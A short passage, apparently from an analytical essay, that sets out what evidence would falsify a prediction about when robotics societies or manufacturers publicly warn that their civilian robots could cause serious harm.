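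The prediction would be wrong if a recognised robotics society, or several leading manufacturers together, publicly warned that their civilian robots could cause serious harm before such a robot had caused any and before a law forced them to address the risk. A new safety standard would not count, because it is restraint without a warning. If the warning came only after the robots had suddenly become much more capable, it would still support the idea that perceived power matters. The rule would have failed if roboticists gave the warning while they still thought their machines weak and faced little scrutiny.
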